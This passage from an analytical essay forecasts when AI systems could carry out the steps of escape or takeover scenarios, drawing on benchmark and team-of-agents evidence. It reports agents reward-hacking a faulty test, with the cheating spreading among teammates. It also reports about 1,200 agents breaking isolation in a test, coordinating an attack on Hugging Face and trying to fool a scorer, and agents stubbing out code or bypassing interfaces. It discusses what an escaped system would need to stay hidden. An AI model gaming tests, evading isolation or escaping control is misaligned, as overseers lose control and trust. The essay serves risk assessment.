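The median team finished 1.36 times as fast as a single agent when the researchers assigned the jobs in advance, but only 0.88 times as fast, and so slower than one agent, when the copies had to divide the jobs themselves. Copies edited the same file at the same time, replaced files that a teammate had finished, and began jobs before the code they relied on existed. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. One advantage of self-organizing teams was that a fast copy could pick up work that a slow one had not started.

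Mieczkowski and colleagues wrote down in advance which jobs depended on which. A scenario step has no such list, and working out the dependencies is part of the work of combining the pieces, which a sum of hours omits.

### Why copies are unlike extra staff

Using copies avoids one of the delays that Brooks described. A new employee may need months of training, but a new copy starts with all the model's skills and lacks only knowledge of the particular project, which it has to get from files, messages or notes. An operator can also duplicate a running copy, including everything it has read so far.

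Copies of a model also share its weaknesses. If 100 engineers each have an even chance of solving a problem, at least one will very likely solve it, because their training and habits differ. But 100 copies tend to try similar things and fail at the same point.

METR's repeated runs show this tendency. GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its time horizon, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency across 26 AI systems. They looked at sets of repeated runs, where each set contained one system's runs on one task. In 83 percent of the sets, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. That figure would be about 60 percent if the runs in a set were independent and their chance of success depended only on the system and the length of the task.

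This greatly reduces the value of extra attempts. Six independent tries with a 50 percent chance each would succeed at least once 98 percent of the time (1 − 0.5⁶). Under the GPT-5 pattern, six tries add nothing on the third of tasks that the model always solves or the third that it never solves. If the chance is 50 percent on the mixed third, the overall chance of at least one success is

1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 0.98 = 0.66

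or about 66 percent. With a slope of 0.6, raising the chance from 50 percent to 98 would be worth 6.9 doublings of the time horizon, or about 25 months of progress at the recent rate. Raising it to 66 percent is worth 1.1 doublings, or about four months. A forecaster who treats copies as independent could therefore expect a step almost two years too early.

If the tasks that GPT-5 never solved were impossible for it, even a million copies could not raise the figure above 67 percent. But METR ran each task only six times, which is too few to show that a task is impossible. A model that succeeds once in a hundred tries has a 94 percent chance of failing six times in a row, yet it would succeed about ten times in 1,000 separate tries. METR's data show that a handful of extra copies adds little, but they can't show how much thousands would add.

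Extra tries also help only if somebody can recognize a successful one. An operator who has a reliable test for a program can run 1,000 copies and keep a version that passes. If the copies instead write 1,000 draft plans that nobody can test, the operator still has to choose one, and a vote among the copies would favor any mistake that most of them share.

A faulty test can be worse than none, because it can select for cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so that correct code failed it. The agents were told not to write code just to pass that test, but 7 percent of those working alone did so anyway. If an operator gave such a problem to 1,000 isolated copies and kept only the programs that passed, about 70 would remain, all from copies that had cheated.

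### When teams do better than a single agent

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is one of the broadest comparisons between teams and single agents. The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, alone and in four kinds of team. In one kind, agents worked separately and a final stage combined their answers. In the other three, a coordinator directed the work, the agents debated with one another, or both. The researchers gave single agents and teams the same total computation, so a team could not win simply by doing more work.

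The largest gain came on a benchmark of the work junior financial analysts do. Single agents succeeded 34.9 percent of the time and teams with a coordinator 63.1 percent, a relative gain of 81 percent. These questions divide naturally, since one agent could read a company's filings while another followed news about regulation and a third examined operations, before the coordinator combined their findings.

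On PlanCraft, a benchmark of planning in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent. The single agent's success rate was 56.8 percent, compared with 34.6 percent for the best kind of team and 17.0 percent for the worst. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the wall. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although the recipe took one step to look up and every agent could already see the inventory. Messages about these unnecessary subtasks used up computation that the agents needed for planning.

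On the other four benchmarks, the differences were mostly smaller. In software engineering, where single agents succeeded 52 percent of the time, all four kinds of team did slightly to moderately worse. Kim and colleagues found that teams generally stopped helping once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45 percent of tasks. They also tried mixing different models, which might have different weaknesses. On a web-browsing benchmark, mixed teams with a coordinator did worse than teams of only the stronger model, and mixed teams that debated gained about two percentage points.

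The fixed budget makes the comparison fair, but it limits how far the results apply to a catastrophe scenario. Kim and colleagues estimated that the number of turns, the rounds in which agents reason and respond, grows faster than the number of agents, from about 7 for a single agent to a projected 157 for a team of ten. With a fixed budget, each extra message leaves less computation for the work. An AI developer, or an AI system with stolen computers, might be able to give every copy a full budget, and its teams would probably lose less from communicating. Most of the tests also used teams of no more than four agents, and the strongest models tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now more than a year old.

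Larger teams completed large software projects in 2026. According to *Claude Code Agent Teams*, a guide to Anthropic's coding tool, Anthropic had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 build a compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. The copies wrote 100,000 lines of code in two weeks at a cost of $20,000, and the finished compiler could process the core of the Linux operating system. No copy was in charge, and each claimed a task by locking it in the shared store of code. This addressed the kind of clash that slowed the self-organizing teams in Mieczkowski and colleagues' experiment.

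METR put Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and a programmer working alone would probably need many months to write a compiler of that size. A forecaster comparing the two figures would have judged the project far out of reach. But a compiler suits a team of copies unusually well, because the definition of the C language already specifies most of what the parts must do and any existing C program can serve as a test. A forecaster shouldn't expect the same result on a step where nobody has written a specification and the only way to test the plan is to carry it out.

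Cost may also limit the size of a team. On a set of application-building tasks, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that each agent used the fewest tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) in teams of about eight. In larger teams, both the total and the amount per agent rose. An operator in a hurry may still accept the extra cost of a larger team, so eight isn't necessarily the most productive size.

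Anthropic studied groups of agents in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), including an experiment that gave 45 agents a shared forum. *Notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a reader's summary on the forum LessWrong, reports that groups found highly parallel work far easier than work requiring coordination. Agents were good at starting helper agents and handing them tasks, but they didn't treat other agents as colleagues with their own goals.

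### How copies behave differently in a team

A team can also make different choices from a single agent running on the same model. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, using five Anthropic models. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions called for catching at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how far to favor safety over cost.

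With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, programs built by teams caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than programs built by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, and 5 points or less for the other two models. In another task, the agents had to recommend popular news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. So neither a model's ability nor its behavior when working alone reliably predicted how a team of its copies would behave.

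Transcripts of the sepsis runs suggest why. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it was missing patients, and less likely to try to fix the problem once they noticed it. These three differences statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap, although they explained the results on the news task much less well. Each programmer had a module to finish, but no one was responsible for testing the whole program. A forecaster who adds up the hours for the pieces also leaves out this testing.

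Having agents review one another's work or talk in a group chat did not reliably close the gap. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and make one programmer responsible for meeting them, with permission to change anyone's code. Srinivasan and colleagues measured which goal the agents favored, so their results don't show that teams are less capable. But because the results show that a few lines of instructions can change how well a team attends to the whole system, forecasters should be cautious about treating today's coordination failures as lasting obstacles.

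Agents in a team can also copy one another's mistakes. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six models, many of them in teams with a shared record of what each member had submitted. Four percent of agents cheated on the faulty test when the record contained only honest work, compared with 94 percent when it contained a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Rejecting the cheats helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

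Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbors, and planted in each network one agent that always cheated. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three rounds, but it reached only 12 percent when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. Models also differed greatly, with Claude Opus 5.5 reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

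Copies that communicate may therefore be even less independent than copies that work apart. An error rate measured on single agents can be far too low for a team, because when one copy takes a bad shortcut, the others may imitate it. Vaid suggests that agents copied the cheats partly because they saw working code in the record. A record of honest solutions to a hard problem could presumably help a team just as much.

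Cheating carried over much less through written notes than through a continuing conversation. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents cheated again on a new problem 70 percent of the time if they continued in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the rate was 39 percent, close to the 32 percent for agents who had seen no cheat. This limits the spread of bad habits, but copies may also lose useful experience when they hand over a long task.

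### Coordination among 1,200 agents

The largest well-documented case of agents coordinating occurred in July 2026, during an OpenAI cybersecurity test in which tens of thousands of agents were supposed to work in isolation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to communicate through a shared message board. Between July 8 and July 13, these agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

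A group of 1,200 contains 719,400 pairs, more than ten times the number of messages and files. The agents could manage with far fewer messages than pairs because one post on the board could reach everyone. They also developed a loose hierarchy. One agent, during its active periods, sent about 10 percent of all assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to this coordinator. The agents adopted words for claiming a task, pausing work and vetoing a plan, but they still duplicated effort and sometimes came into conflict.

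Some agents gave up their chance of completing their own task to run an experiment whose result only the others could use. A human manager would struggle to get employees to do this, and it let the group learn things no agent could have learned alone. The group also depended on a few members. Around the start of July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, and the investigators could not determine why. By that morning, all the central coordinators the investigators had identified in the Hugging Face attack were gone. Activity dropped sharply, partly because the attack had produced little that the agents were looking for.

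Wijk and colleagues judged that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long run. But in the period they examined, the group did not achieve its main aim, a general way to fool the test's automatic scorer. METR (2026) cautions in a footnote that it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. The incident is good evidence that a thousand agents can organize themselves without anyone planning it, but much weaker evidence about how efficiently they can work.

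### No human baseline for directing copies

METR's time horizon can't fill this gap, because none of its tasks involves directing other agents. In the January 2026 post for METR, Kwa described the horizon as the amount of "serial human labor" that an AI system can replace. Every task in the suite was self-contained and none involved a back-and-forth with a person, while most human projects that last months require collaboration. Kwa wrote that there is therefore no right answer to whether a system with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone or would need the usual feedback from a manager.

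The problem is greater for a step that takes thousands of copies. To measure its human working time, METR would have to time skilled people directing thousands of workers who have the same abilities and blind spots, need no training, and start knowing nothing about the project. Nobody has managed a human workforce like this. An ordinary manager's hours would be a poor substitute, because much of that time goes into hiring, training and settling disputes, and because a manager can give a problem that one employee can't solve to another who thinks differently.

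METR could instead time people as they direct AI agents. But the result would depend on how good the agents were, so it would change with each new model and no longer be a fixed measure of the step's difficulty. A forecaster can record the pieces of a step separately from the links between them, but nobody yet has a figure in human hours for links among thousands of copies.

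## Which steps are quick for people but hard for AI systems?

Many AI copies working together can finish a long, divisible step much sooner than its total hours suggest, so forecasters can overestimate how long it will take. They can also underestimate a step's difficulty by assuming that AI systems can already do it because it takes a person very little time.

In the escape scenario, for example, an AI system has to rent computers. Someone who knows the websites could open an account, fill in the forms and sort out a billing question in half an hour. On METR's curve, with a slope of 0.6, a system with a 40-hour horizon would succeed at a half-hour task 98 percent of the time. But METR measured that horizon on software tasks, whereas renting computers involves reading a cluttered page, noticing when it changes and remembering a detail from an earlier message.

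Short steps can also be overlooked because they add little to the total time. Ten half-hour steps take up five hours of a 300-hour scenario. If AI systems succeed at each step 80 percent of the time and can't retry, they complete all ten only about 11 percent of the time.

### Why some hard things take people so little time

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that it is fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. He argued that evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to refine the abilities to see and move, which people inherit, while abstract reasoning is recent and people do it slowly. The time a task takes a person therefore depends partly on how well the human brain is suited to it.

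People also tend not to notice these abilities. A forecaster listing the parts of the rental errand will write "fill in the form" but probably not "see that the price has changed since the last page". Marvin Minsky, another early AI researcher, wrote in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that people are least aware of what their minds do best. An estimate based on a person's own account of the work will leave these steps out.

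People can also do some steps quickly because they know their own circumstances. The research group Epoch AI gave the example of an email about a possible job. The recipient can answer in minutes because they know whether they want the job and when they are free. An AI system may not know either of these things, even if it writes better emails. Timing a newcomer instead of a veteran reveals some of the tasks' dependence on this kind of knowledge. METR, for example, found that its contractors took many times longer than the maintainers of its code. But timing newcomers doesn't reveal where an AI system would have trouble seeing or keeping track of things, because newcomers do both as well as veterans.

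The tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI systems keep changing. Karnofsky (2025) notes in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* that until about a decade ago these tasks included naming the object in a picture, transcribing speech and working out what an ambiguous sentence means. AI systems have since matched people on the long-standing tests of all three. Forecasters therefore need recent measurements of the ability in question.

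### Office work in OSWorld 2.0

Some of the most detailed recent measurements come from *OSWORLD 2.0*, a benchmark that the research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators released in June 2026. It has 108 complete jobs, or workflows, on a desktop computer, in areas ranging from scientific work and video editing to insurance claims. The median workflow takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours of active work, compared with about two minutes for a task in the original OSWorld. The researchers built their own versions of 31 websites, including an email service, a bank and a team chat, to control what happened on them. In some workflows, new messages arrive while the agent is working, and in others the agent has to ask a simulated user for missing information.

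In one workflow, the agent has to prepare an expense claim. It looks up the right account codes in a guide, matches receipts in an email account with charges in a bank account, and finds the employee's details in an old report. A new email then changes what the claim should contain, and the agent has to ask the employee about an inconsistency in the evidence. An office worker would find this tedious but not difficult.

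The workflows have an average of 27 requirements. An agent's partial score on a workflow reflects how many requirements it met, but the agent has to meet them all to complete the workflow. An agent that met each of 27 requirements 95 percent of the time, independently, would complete only a quarter of its workflows.

Claude Opus 4.8, the best model at release, completed 20.6 percent of the workflows, with an average partial score of 54.8 percent. GPT-5.5 completed 13 percent. Longer workflows were harder. GPT-5.5 and the slightly older Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24 percent of workflows that take a person less than 45 minutes and none that take more than 163 minutes.

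Human hours helped predict which workflows agents would fail, but a software horizon would have greatly overstated how many they would complete. With a slope of 0.6, the 12-hour horizon of the earlier Opus 4.6 implies more than 90 percent success on anything under 45 minutes. If a typical short workflow takes half an hour, a 22 percent success rate corresponds to a horizon of about 7 minutes, roughly 100 times shorter than 12 hours. This is at the top of the 40- to 100-fold range METR found for visual computer use in 2025. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a forecaster who used the software horizon would expect success about two years too early.

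XLANG's researchers also compared difficulty for people with difficulty for agents. They classed a workflow as hard for agents if five models of differing strength averaged a partial score below 0.3.

| Time a skilled person needs | Workflows (inferred from the percentages) | Share hard for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 9 | 44 percent |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 61 | 57 percent |
| Over 2 hours | 38 | 76 percent |

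The top row covers workflows that take people under 30 minutes, which the researchers count as easy. The published percentages fit a split with only nine such workflows, so the 44 percent probably represents four of them. The low completion rate across all 108 workflows is much stronger evidence that these agents struggled with ordinary computer work.

### How the agents failed

Most of the failures that the original OSWorld paper examined came from inaccurate mouse clicks. By 2026, agents could click and write code well enough, and failed for other reasons.

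In a purchase-order workflow, a chat message changed one of the rules while the agent was reading another request, and a later message changed the budget and the permitted vendors. Agents disregarded the messages and kept working from the old rules. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed an approval.

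An AI agent on a travel-booking site tried to close a promotional pop-up that was drifting across the screen. It could see the close button in its screenshot, but the button had moved by the time it clicked. A person closes such a pop-up in a second, so no estimate of working hours would include this step.

Agents also guessed when they should have asked. When applying for a document that exchange visitors to the United States need, weaker agents submitted incomplete forms instead of asking the user for the missing financial evidence. During long runs, agents lost track of required file formats and exact amounts. They rarely went back over their work. Error recovery and repair made up less than 7 percent of any model's activity.

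Some of these lapses would be more serious for an AI system trying to stay hidden than for an office assistant. One agent uploaded a project to a code-hosting site without noticing that it contained a secret access key. Another saw that the computer had about 398 megabytes free, then downloaded 372 megabytes of audio and filled the disk.

But agents don't always have to use the screen. GPT-5.5 did 78 percent of its work through code, files and direct connections to programs. In about a third of their runs, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface. XLANG's researchers treat this as a safety problem, and GPT-5.5's shortcuts sometimes spoiled the result, as with the protected row. For a forecaster, though, an agent's poor vision matters only for steps that can't be done without the screen. Renting computers often can be, because many providers let customers order through a program.

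### Scores after the summer of 2026

Newer models soon scored much higher. According to Digitalic's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on the offline part of OSWorld 2.0, taking about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7 percent and took about 75 minutes. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* reports 72.9 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. It is unclear whether these figures are partial scores or completion rates. The best result rose in about ten weeks from 55 to 73 percent if they are partial scores, or from 21 to 73 percent, closing most of the gap to 100 percent, if they are completion rates. The offline tasks may also be easier than the full set.

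OpenAI had worked on some of the same weaknesses. Digitalic reports that OpenAI trained Astra to ask a question when the answer could change the outcome and to wait for a reply before important decisions. An experimental feature of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, lets the model keep notes and look up earlier requirements and failed attempts during long jobs.

Even so, similar failures appeared in ShellBench, a later test of personal errands in an environment full of emails, calendars, receipts and outdated information. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which summarizes a TechCrunch report, says that models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each attempted every task three times. Astra had the highest score but succeeded all three times on fewer than half of the tasks. In one task, agents failed to allow for picking up a child from school in 79.5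 percent of cases. In another, they recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3 percent of cases.

The software around the model also affected the results. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56 percent with one set of tools and 38.1 percent with another. A score on such a test therefore measures a model in a particular setup, and a better setup might raise it considerably.

### A gap that closed in eight months

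ARC-AGI-3, a test from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, shows how quickly a large gap can shrink. It consists of small game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to find out by experiment what each action does and what counts as winning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that when the foundation released the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the best models scored under 1 percent. The score also depends on the number of actions, so solutions that take many more than people need earn little credit.

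By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 percent on the foundation's standard setup and 99.9 percent on OpenAI's own, according to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted to OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) reports that ARC Prize verified the 100 percent score. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

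Changing the setup therefore raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 37 points in September. The standard setup is better for comparing models, because every model gets the same tools. The adapted setup is more informative about what a determined operator could achieve, since the operator would use whatever tools worked best. But OpenAI could adapt its setup to a known type of puzzle, while an operator may not know what a scenario step will require until the AI system is attempting it.

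Scores on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of visual puzzles from the same foundation, followed a similar course. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 model scored 3 percent in May 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 95 percent, according to Journal du Net.

### Judgement without quick feedback

In games and computer workflows, software can usually check whether an agent has succeeded. In its November 2026 update, METR also tested models on work where success is a matter of judgement. According to Newsroom America, which summarizes coverage by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of what AI systems can do and had its researchers score them. METR's staff did not consider any of the tests useful. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

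According to the same summary, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The higher rating seems hard to reconcile with the newer models producing nothing useful, unless the bar is for competent work and METR's staff wanted something they would adopt. Either way, the models improved over the year, but the ratings are too coarse to show how fast.

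Some steps that are quick for people are hard for AI systems partly because of how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. This works well when software can check thousands of answers a day. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because the choice may take months to prove right or wrong.

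People learn judgement slowly too. A senior researcher may take ten years to learn which kinds of experiment give disappointing results, then use that knowledge to reject a proposal in five minutes. A forecaster who times the decision leaves out the ten years of learning.

In the title of METR's update, Kinniment and colleagues describe the capabilities relevant to AI research as "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure". METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America. Without such a trend, a forecaster has no doubling time for judgement and can't calculate how long AI systems will take to become capable of a step that requires it, as they would for a software step.

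TechRadar also reports that agents working on OpenAI's own research still struggle with research judgement and experiment planning, and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. But not everything that sounds like judgement is hard for them. From August to October, agents succeeded at an estimated 58 percent of analytical assignments, compared with 43 percent of assignments to build research infrastructure.

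### Lasting weakness or short delay?

If all these gaps are temporary, a forecaster can just add some months to the date for the affected steps. Karnofsky's history favors this view, since many prominent claims about what AI systems couldn't do soon proved false. Results on OSWorld, a test of AI systems, also favor it. In 2025, Epoch AI reported that people succeeded at about 73 percent of the original version's tasks, taking a median of 112 seconds, while the best AI systems managed a little over 40 percent. By June 2026, Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5 percent on a revised version.

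But that same model completed only a fifth of the workflows in OSWorld 2.0. Being able to do two-minute tasks did not mean it could keep track of a two-hour job. Benchmark designers also tend to look for tasks that current AI systems fail, so there will nearly always be a new test with low scores. This makes AI systems look weaker than they would on a random sample of work. But designers can still find ordinary tasks that the best systems fail, and a scenario step might include some of them.

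The difficulty of checking some work is a better reason to expect lasting gaps. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers easily. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check. Naam goes further and argues that the gap between test-based projections and real work is growing every month.

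OpenAI's figures partly support Naam. Fitting METR's kind of curve to the success rates for March and October, with two-to-four-hour tasks counted as about 2.8 hours, gives a rough horizon for each month. The length of task that agents complete half the time rose from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 15 minutes, doubling every five months. The length they complete 80 percent of the time rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. The 80 percent figures are uncertain because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than those it was fitted to, though the October figure matches Naam's. On these estimates, agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

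This counts against the view that all such gaps will close within months. A quick step in a scenario often has to succeed nearly every time, and that reliability seems to have improved slowly in real research work. OpenAI's figures don't show why the short tasks failed. Some may have depended on things only the researcher knew, and an AI system with access to more of the company's messages and records might have completed them.

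The evidence suggests that AI systems face a delay rather than a permanent barrier in perception, computer use and working out unfamiliar rules, probably of between several months and two years. Developers can build practice environments for these abilities and check the results automatically, and scores have risen quickly once developers had a test to improve on. There is too little evidence to say whether judgement with slow feedback faces a delay or a permanent barrier. One year of improvement on METR's rating scale is evidence against a permanent barrier, but it doesn't show when AI systems will match a good researcher.

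### Scenario steps that rely on these abilities

In the escape scenario, human working time especially understates how hard it is for an AI system to handle the errands of running an operation over months. A system living on rented computers has to notice that a provider has changed its terms, answer a question about an invoice and remember which account it opened under which name. Each errand takes a person minutes, but ShellBench suggests that agents still mishandle many like it. Human time understates the difficulty of staying hidden even more, because that requires attention to side effects, such as a leaked key or a full disk, that nobody listed as tasks. Dealing with a suspicious person and handling physical equipment add further difficulty.

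Exploring an unfamiliar computer network looks like less of an obstacle for AI systems than it did in early 2026. Much like ARC-AGI-3, it involves trying actions, working out what they do and forming a plan, and a network also provides text to read and commands to type. AI systems scored under 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in March, but by September those scores were no longer a good reason to expect this step to delay them.

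In scenarios where AI systems speed up AI research, the short steps that matter most are choosing which experiment to run, judging whether a surprising result is real, and checking whether a test measures what it should. A research lead might choose among ten projects in a 20-minute meeting, which a table of human working times would list as a short task. If an AI system chooses badly, thousands of copies may work on the wrong project for weeks.

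## Which steps take people years, or defeat them, but not AI systems?

Human hours can also make a step look years away when AI systems can already do it. Suppose an AI system in the escape scenario has to convert half a million lines of code from one programming language to another. Three engineers might need a year, or about 6,000 hours. That is 7.2 doublings beyond a 40-hour time horizon, so a forecaster would expect AI systems to reach an even chance of completing the step about 26 months from now. In May 2026, one engineer working with AI agents did a job of this size in 11 days.

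A step may take people years because it involves a lot of reading and writing, draws on more fields than one person can learn, or requires searching through a huge number of possibilities. None of these has to slow an AI system down as much.

### Sheer volume

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how a version of Claude converted Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. The Zig code was 535,496 lines long. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun and works at Anthropic, ran as many as 64 copies of Claude at once, and at their fastest they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who already knew the code well would have taken about a year.

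A person who spent five seconds on each line would need 744 hours to read the original once. The agents kept Bun's structure and translated it file by file, so much of the human time in Sumner's estimate would have gone into reading and typing. Splitting the files among copies saved time, and each copy also read and wrote far faster than a person.

The agents could also check the new code for errors, because Bun already had a test suite with more than a million checks that worked whichever language Bun was written in. In two days, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23. Sumner still had to supervise. For instance, when told to make the code compile, agents replaced troublesome functions with empty placeholders until Sumner changed their instructions. The finished version passed every test but introduced 19 known faults, which the team later fixed.

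Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, tests large jobs without this supervision. A model has to recreate an existing program without access to its source code and match its output, including on tests the model never sees. Claude Opus 4.7 recreated gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251, and failed one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI believes an engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks, a range so wide that forecasts based on its two ends differ by 11 months. The model may have seen gotree's public code in training, but models also recreated some programs they showed no sign of having memorized.

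The amount of work matters even less for AI systems when a step only requires reading. In 2025, Epoch AI noted that AI systems could already quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

### Knowledge that no one person has

METR times skilled professionals, so its measurements leave out the years people spend learning a field. In the podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Filan worried that this makes tasks of different difficulty look alike. Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand and solving a simple differential equation may both take a couple of minutes for people who know how, though far fewer people can solve the equation.

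METR's approach assumes that somebody has all the expertise a task needs. If nobody has mastered all the fields a step combines, the forecaster has to add time for one person to learn the missing fields, or for several specialists to explain their work to one another. An AI model may have learned all of these fields in training.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* (2026) gives an example of how much time people can spend learning an unfamiliar field. Its Claude Mythos Preview model spent about a week finding a better attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption method whose full version remains secure. Anthropic's researchers, who were not cryptography experts, then spent several hundred hours learning enough to check the result and writing it up. Adding 400 hours of study to a 40-hour step would delay its forecast date by about a year.

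### Fast search with a checkable answer

Computers have long been able to outdo people by trying many possibilities. Epoch AI cites a calculation that time horizons measured on chess would already have reached hours or days by the early 1990s. The conversion from chess ratings to hours is speculative, but the calculation shows how misleading a time horizon can be when it is measured in a field that suits computers.

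A more recent case is HAWK, a method for signing digital messages that was meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found a weakness that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Finding and verifying the weakness took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The person working with the model was not an expert in the relevant branch of cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project. *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) notes that HAWK's designers withdrew it. No system in use depended on HAWK.

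The model could test the HAWK result by running it on a computer, but the AES attack requires far too much computation to carry out. Two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the AES result was correct. A step that requires a reliable answer may therefore take a long time even if an AI system finds the answer quickly.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis in November 2026 after about six weeks of work with Claude, an AI system. The hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed, had been open since Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets software check every logical step. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports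 that two independent groups confirmed the proof the next day.

Breadth of knowledge seems to have helped. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that Alpöge acknowledged limited mastery of some of the mathematics in the proof. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas nobody had linked. A model trained on many areas is well placed to find such connections.

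The best human comparison is Alessandro Masullo, who worked for nearly 12 years without AI and released an incomplete proof on the same day, according to *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026). If Masullo worked on it full-time, that is about 24,000 hours. A forecaster starting from a 40-hour horizon would have expected AI systems to need another 33 months. Other forecasters were further off and still expected a proof in 2035 a week before the announcement, according to the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

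### What the human figures measure

None of the human figures in these cases comes from timing people who completed the same task.

| Case | Time with AI | Human figure | Where the human figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converting Bun | 11 days | Three engineers for a year | Estimate by Bun's creator |
| Recreating gotree | 14 hours | 2 to 17 weeks | Estimate by the benchmark's developers |
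| Weakness in HAWK | 60 hours | Two years | Length of the expert review |
| Riemann hypothesis | About six weeks | Nearly 12 years | One mathematician's unfinished attempt |

Two years is almost 300 times as long as 60 hours, but that ratio doesn't measure how much faster Mythos Preview worked than the experts. Nobody recorded how many hours the reviewers spent on HAWK, and they would have had other work to do. The AI figures don't isolate the AI's effort either, since Sumner and Alpöge guided the work and several copies often ran at once. The cases show that human time can greatly overstate how far away a step is, but they only roughly indicate by how much.

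These examples also include only successes. Hindustan Times reports that AI has helped solve hundreds of long-standing mathematical problems since September 2026. To calculate a success rate, a forecaster would need to know how many problems the models tried and failed to solve.

### Steps nobody has done

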